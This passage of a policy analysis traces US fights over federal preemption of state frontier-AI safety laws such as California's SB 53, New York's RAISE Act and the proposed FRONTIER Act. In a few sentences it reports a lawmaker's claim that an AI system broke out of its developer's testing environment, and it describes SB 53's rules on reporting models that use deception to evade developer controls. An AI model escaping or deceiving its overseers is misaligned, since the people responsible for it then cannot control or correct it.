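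Encode values state authority mainly because states have been willing to pass safety rules and Congress hasn't. A governor who believes in state authority for its own sake would also defend Florida's right to pass a weak AI law, or none. Both would oppose a moratorium on state laws, but they could disagree about a strict federal safety law that displaced state ones. However, Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* reports that DeSantis had also complained that Congress wanted to block states without a "coherent regulatory scheme", which suggests that he might accept preemption if Congress offered one.

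Senators who had fought preemption in Congress also differed over what to do next. Josh Hawley of Missouri wanted to keep it out of the defense bill for good. But Blackburn, who had led the effort to strike the moratorium, said she would work with Trump on the federal framework that the order called for. Among Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned a bill to repeal the order, while Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, condemned the order.

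### What federal law would they accept?

Few of these opponents were against federal regulation, but nearly all agreed that Washington should not remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones. In a 2025 letter, Common Sense Media, Encode and others called federal action "welcome" so long as it did not come "at the expense of states' constitutional authority". Over a dozen whistleblowers and their supporters, including former employees of leading AI companies, told Congress not to accept preemption in exchange for federal whistleblower protections, according to MacKenzie's *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption*.

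In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that offered audits and safety reports for the largest developers in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws about developing models. Public Citizen called it "a disastrous proposal" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling", and the leaders of two unions gave it a "hard no". The Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety group that had signed the November letter, was less critical. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, supported the audits and appreciated the attempt but still thought states should lead, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*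 (2026).

ARI organised another letter from state lawmakers, who feared that companies would use the ban in court against laws it was never meant to cover, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but he thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written, and he wanted Congress to fix it.

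Encode took a similar view of the revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Calvin called it "meaningfully better" than the draft and "very much a step in the right direction", but said important issues remained. The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects of the laws Encode had worked for. Calvin did not endorse the bill, but his praise suggests that Encode might accept less state authority over frontier models in return for strong enough federal rules.

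Public Citizen was judging the June draft and Calvin the July bill, so they weren't disagreeing about the same text. But the groups do have different things to lose. The FRONTIER Act would spare state laws that protect minors or regulate businesses that use AI, which matter most to the children's and consumer groups. A group concerned mainly with catastrophic risk would lose more state power under the bill, but would also gain more from its federal audits.

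Floor preemption might keep the groups united. Caitriona Fitzgerald, EPIC's deputy director, had called for it the day after Trump signed the order, saying a federal law could set "a strong floor" and leave states free to deal with new risks. On 19 November 2026 Trahan adopted the idea in a summary of the bill, which would let more protective state laws survive. That would address Haworth's complaint about a ceiling. It would do little to satisfy Chip Roy, the conservative Texas congressman who had called federal preemption a "non-starter" in June. Someone would also still have to decide which of two differently written laws protects people more.

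## What happened to SB 53, the RAISE Act and other state AI laws?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both of which Encode had worked for, were still law in December 2026. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and the act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over either law. It challenged laws in Colorado and Minnesota instead. By the end of the year, a bill in Congress threatened SB 53 and the RAISE Act more than the order did.

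### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

SB 53 and the RAISE Act share most of their wording. Both cover "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and both put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage. For example, a model might escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.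 About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses, and report serious safety incidents. But only the large companies face civil penalties for breaking these rules. Neither law lets officials block a model because it is dangerous.

SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and that such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under SB 53, a breakout that hurts no one is reportable only if the model used deception to get around its developer's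 controls and this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Even then, the developer need not report it if it happened in a test designed to provoke that behaviour, so some alarming near misses could stay private.

The laws differ mainly in enforcement. The New York column below is based on the text of the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
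|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| State body in charge | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
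| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with a share of the office's costs |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None |

New York's office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, so the RAISE Act could become stricter without another vote in the legislature.

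Lawmakers softened SB 53 as it moved through the California legislature. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The analysis also supports Encode's account of its role, listing it as one of three sponsors alongside Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

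### How New York signed and rewrote the RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed a stricter bill than the one that became law. City & State New York (2025) reported that Hochul opened negotiations by proposing text almost identical to SB 53, and the two sides seemed deadlocked for a while. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she could not replace it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

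New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it soon afterwards. Hochul and Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, made such a deal, which replaced much of the bill with California's wording but kept several of the legislature's provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

The evidence suggests that factors other than the order weakened the RAISE Act's text. Hochul complained in her signing memorandum that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) attributed the changes to aggressive lobbying by technology companies and other interested parties. California's law had also given Hochul a ready alternative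 since September. The order may have strengthened the companies' position in the last week of bargaining, but no one seems to have produced evidence that it did.

Hochul presented the law as a response to federal inaction and said it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". The alignment weakens the administration's case against the two laws, since a company that complies with one has already done most of the work needed to comply with the other. Both laws also let state officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if it is about as strict.

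Encode does not appear to have issued a statement on the signing, though it later claimed some credit for the law.

### How the administration used the order

The AI Litigation Task Force was active by April 2026. On 9 April, xAI sued Colorado over its algorithmic discrimination law, and two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement completely. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, counts this as the Task Force's first win.

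Colorado stopped enforcing the law, which was a win in practice. But the state had already agreed to stop before the court acted, so the court's decision is weak evidence that the department's equal protection argument was right. On 14 May Governor Polis signed a narrower replacement, which focuses on telling people when a company uses AI to make important decisions about them.

In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in a case it has not joined.

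The Minnesota filing matters more to Encode's coalition than the Colorado case does. Fake nude images of classmates were one of the main examples in the letter Encode helped lead in June 2025. Sacks had promised at the signing that the administration would protect "kid safety", but the department still sided against a law that protects children from sexual deepfakes. Minnesota's ban protects adults too, so the department could argue that it wasn't attacking a child safety law.

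The administration did much less with federal money. The Commerce Department's overdue list of onerous laws seems never to have been published, and there is no sign that any state has lost BEAD funds because of an AI law. Without the list, the FCC had no deadline, and the FTC had only proposed its policy statement.

In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI task force. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and serves as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). Its aim is to keep AI from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). Its job differs from that of the AI Litigation Task Force, which is to sue states, and it is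 unclear whether the new group will replace the older one or work beside it.

The department probably left SB 53 alone partly because its argument about discrimination does not fit a law on safety disclosures. The administration had also become more worried about the risks SB 53 addresses. In November 2025, the leaked draft of the order had dismissed those risks as speculative. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities, and Bullock saw "a remarkable shift" in what Trump's officials said and did about AI. In early June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to a story carried by ArcaMax. That would have made it awkward for the administration to argue in court that California had little to gain from regulating such models.

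The RAISE Act has not yet been tested in the same way because companies do not have to comply with it until January. It could still be challenged then.

### Did the order deter states?

New York is the clearest counterexample to Billen's prediction of a huge chilling effect on the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after Trump issued the order, and approved the amended version after the Task Force's deadline for starting work. Illinois is another counterexample. Its legislature passed SB 315, a bill on the same subject as California's and New York's laws, shortly before June 2026, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reported that similar bills were moving through the legislatures of Michigan and Massachusetts.

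The Justice Department probably sped up Colorado's retreat from its original AI law, but it is much harder to say that the state would otherwise have kept it. Colorado stopped enforcing the law, which the order had singled out, on the day the department went to court, and replaced it within three weeks. But Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser already had doubts about the law, businesses disliked it, and xAI had sued before the department got involved.

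Colorado also kept regulating AI. On 29 May it enacted protections for chatbot users, according to the news aggregator *Tech Law & AI Regulation Curator*. From January 2027 the law will require disclosures and suicide-prevention resources and ban romantic or sexual interactions with minors. Legislators may have felt safer because the administration had promised to spare child safety laws. If so, the order influenced which AI laws Colorado was willing to defend, a narrower effect than Billen predicted.

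CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a broader survey, also gives Billen some support. It compared state bills on frontier AI up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. Fear of the administration could explain that pattern, but so could industry lobbying, and the pattern began before the order. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and California cut SB 53's penalties before Trump signed the order.

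The states that passed frontier laws are also a weak test of the threat to broadband money, because none of them is poor and rural. In a poor rural state, legislators deterred by the threat would quietly drop bills or never introduce them, and those bills are hard to count. The White House told Utah Republicans in February that it opposed their AI bill, but that was direct lobbying and did not depend on the order.

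Billen's prediction was too sweeping, because several states went ahead and the government never carried out the funding threat that was supposed to deter the others. A smaller chilling effect is still quite plausible, especially in the first months, when legislatures were in session and did not know whether Commerce was about to publish its list.

### Why Congress is the greater threat

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told The New Republic that the push for preemption was "a Night of the Living Dead" because "it keeps coming back". The push continued on 20 March 2026, when the White House published the proposals for Congress that the order had called for, including preemption of state AI laws.

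A federal statute could override state AI laws, which the executive order could not do. SB 53 provides that it does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", so if Congress clearly displaced part of the law, companies could stop obeying that part without California first losing a long constitutional case.

The Great American AI Act, the June draft with the three-year ban, borrowed heavily from the state laws it would have displaced. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft largely shared those laws' definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk, but set penalties of up to $1 million per day. Even so, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026) said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

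Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Its preemption is narrower than the draft's, covering only new obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that do not target developers, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

This would be a fairly mild restriction for most state AI laws, but a severe one for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they consist mostly of risk transparency and incident reporting requirements. SB 53's whistleblower protections would be more likely to survive.

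The effect on both laws depends largely on the word "new", which also appears in the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If it means obligations created after the bill passes, SB 53's existing duties could stay in force, though California could not strengthen them. New York would have more to lose, because any rule its new office wrote after that date could be challenged. If "new" means anything beyond what the federal law requires, large parts of both laws could lose force immediately.

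Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the preemption to take effect immediately, while the federal system of private audits would take years to set up. Companies could therefore be free of the state rules before the federal ones worked properly. The revised bill would take less power from the states than the June draft, but the group objects that its preemption has no end date. The June draft's preemption would have lasted three years.

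Supporters think the federal protections are worth that trade-off. The bill requires independent audits, which neither state law does. It also lets the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying. Bullock, who had wanted the June draft fixed, called the revised version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to *What They’re Saying* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but still wanted some flaws fixed.

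Encode's Calvin was more reserved and did not say whether preemption was among the remaining issues. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which also praised the bill, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

The floor preemption that Trahan proposed in November would remove much of the danger to both laws. If Congress gave developers a week to report a serious incident, the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day deadline, but New York's stricter 72-hour deadline would survive. Encode does not appear to have taken a public position on Trahan's change. The change would suit the group's interests well, though companies would lose the single national standard that Obernolte and Trahan had offered them in July.

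On 24 September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
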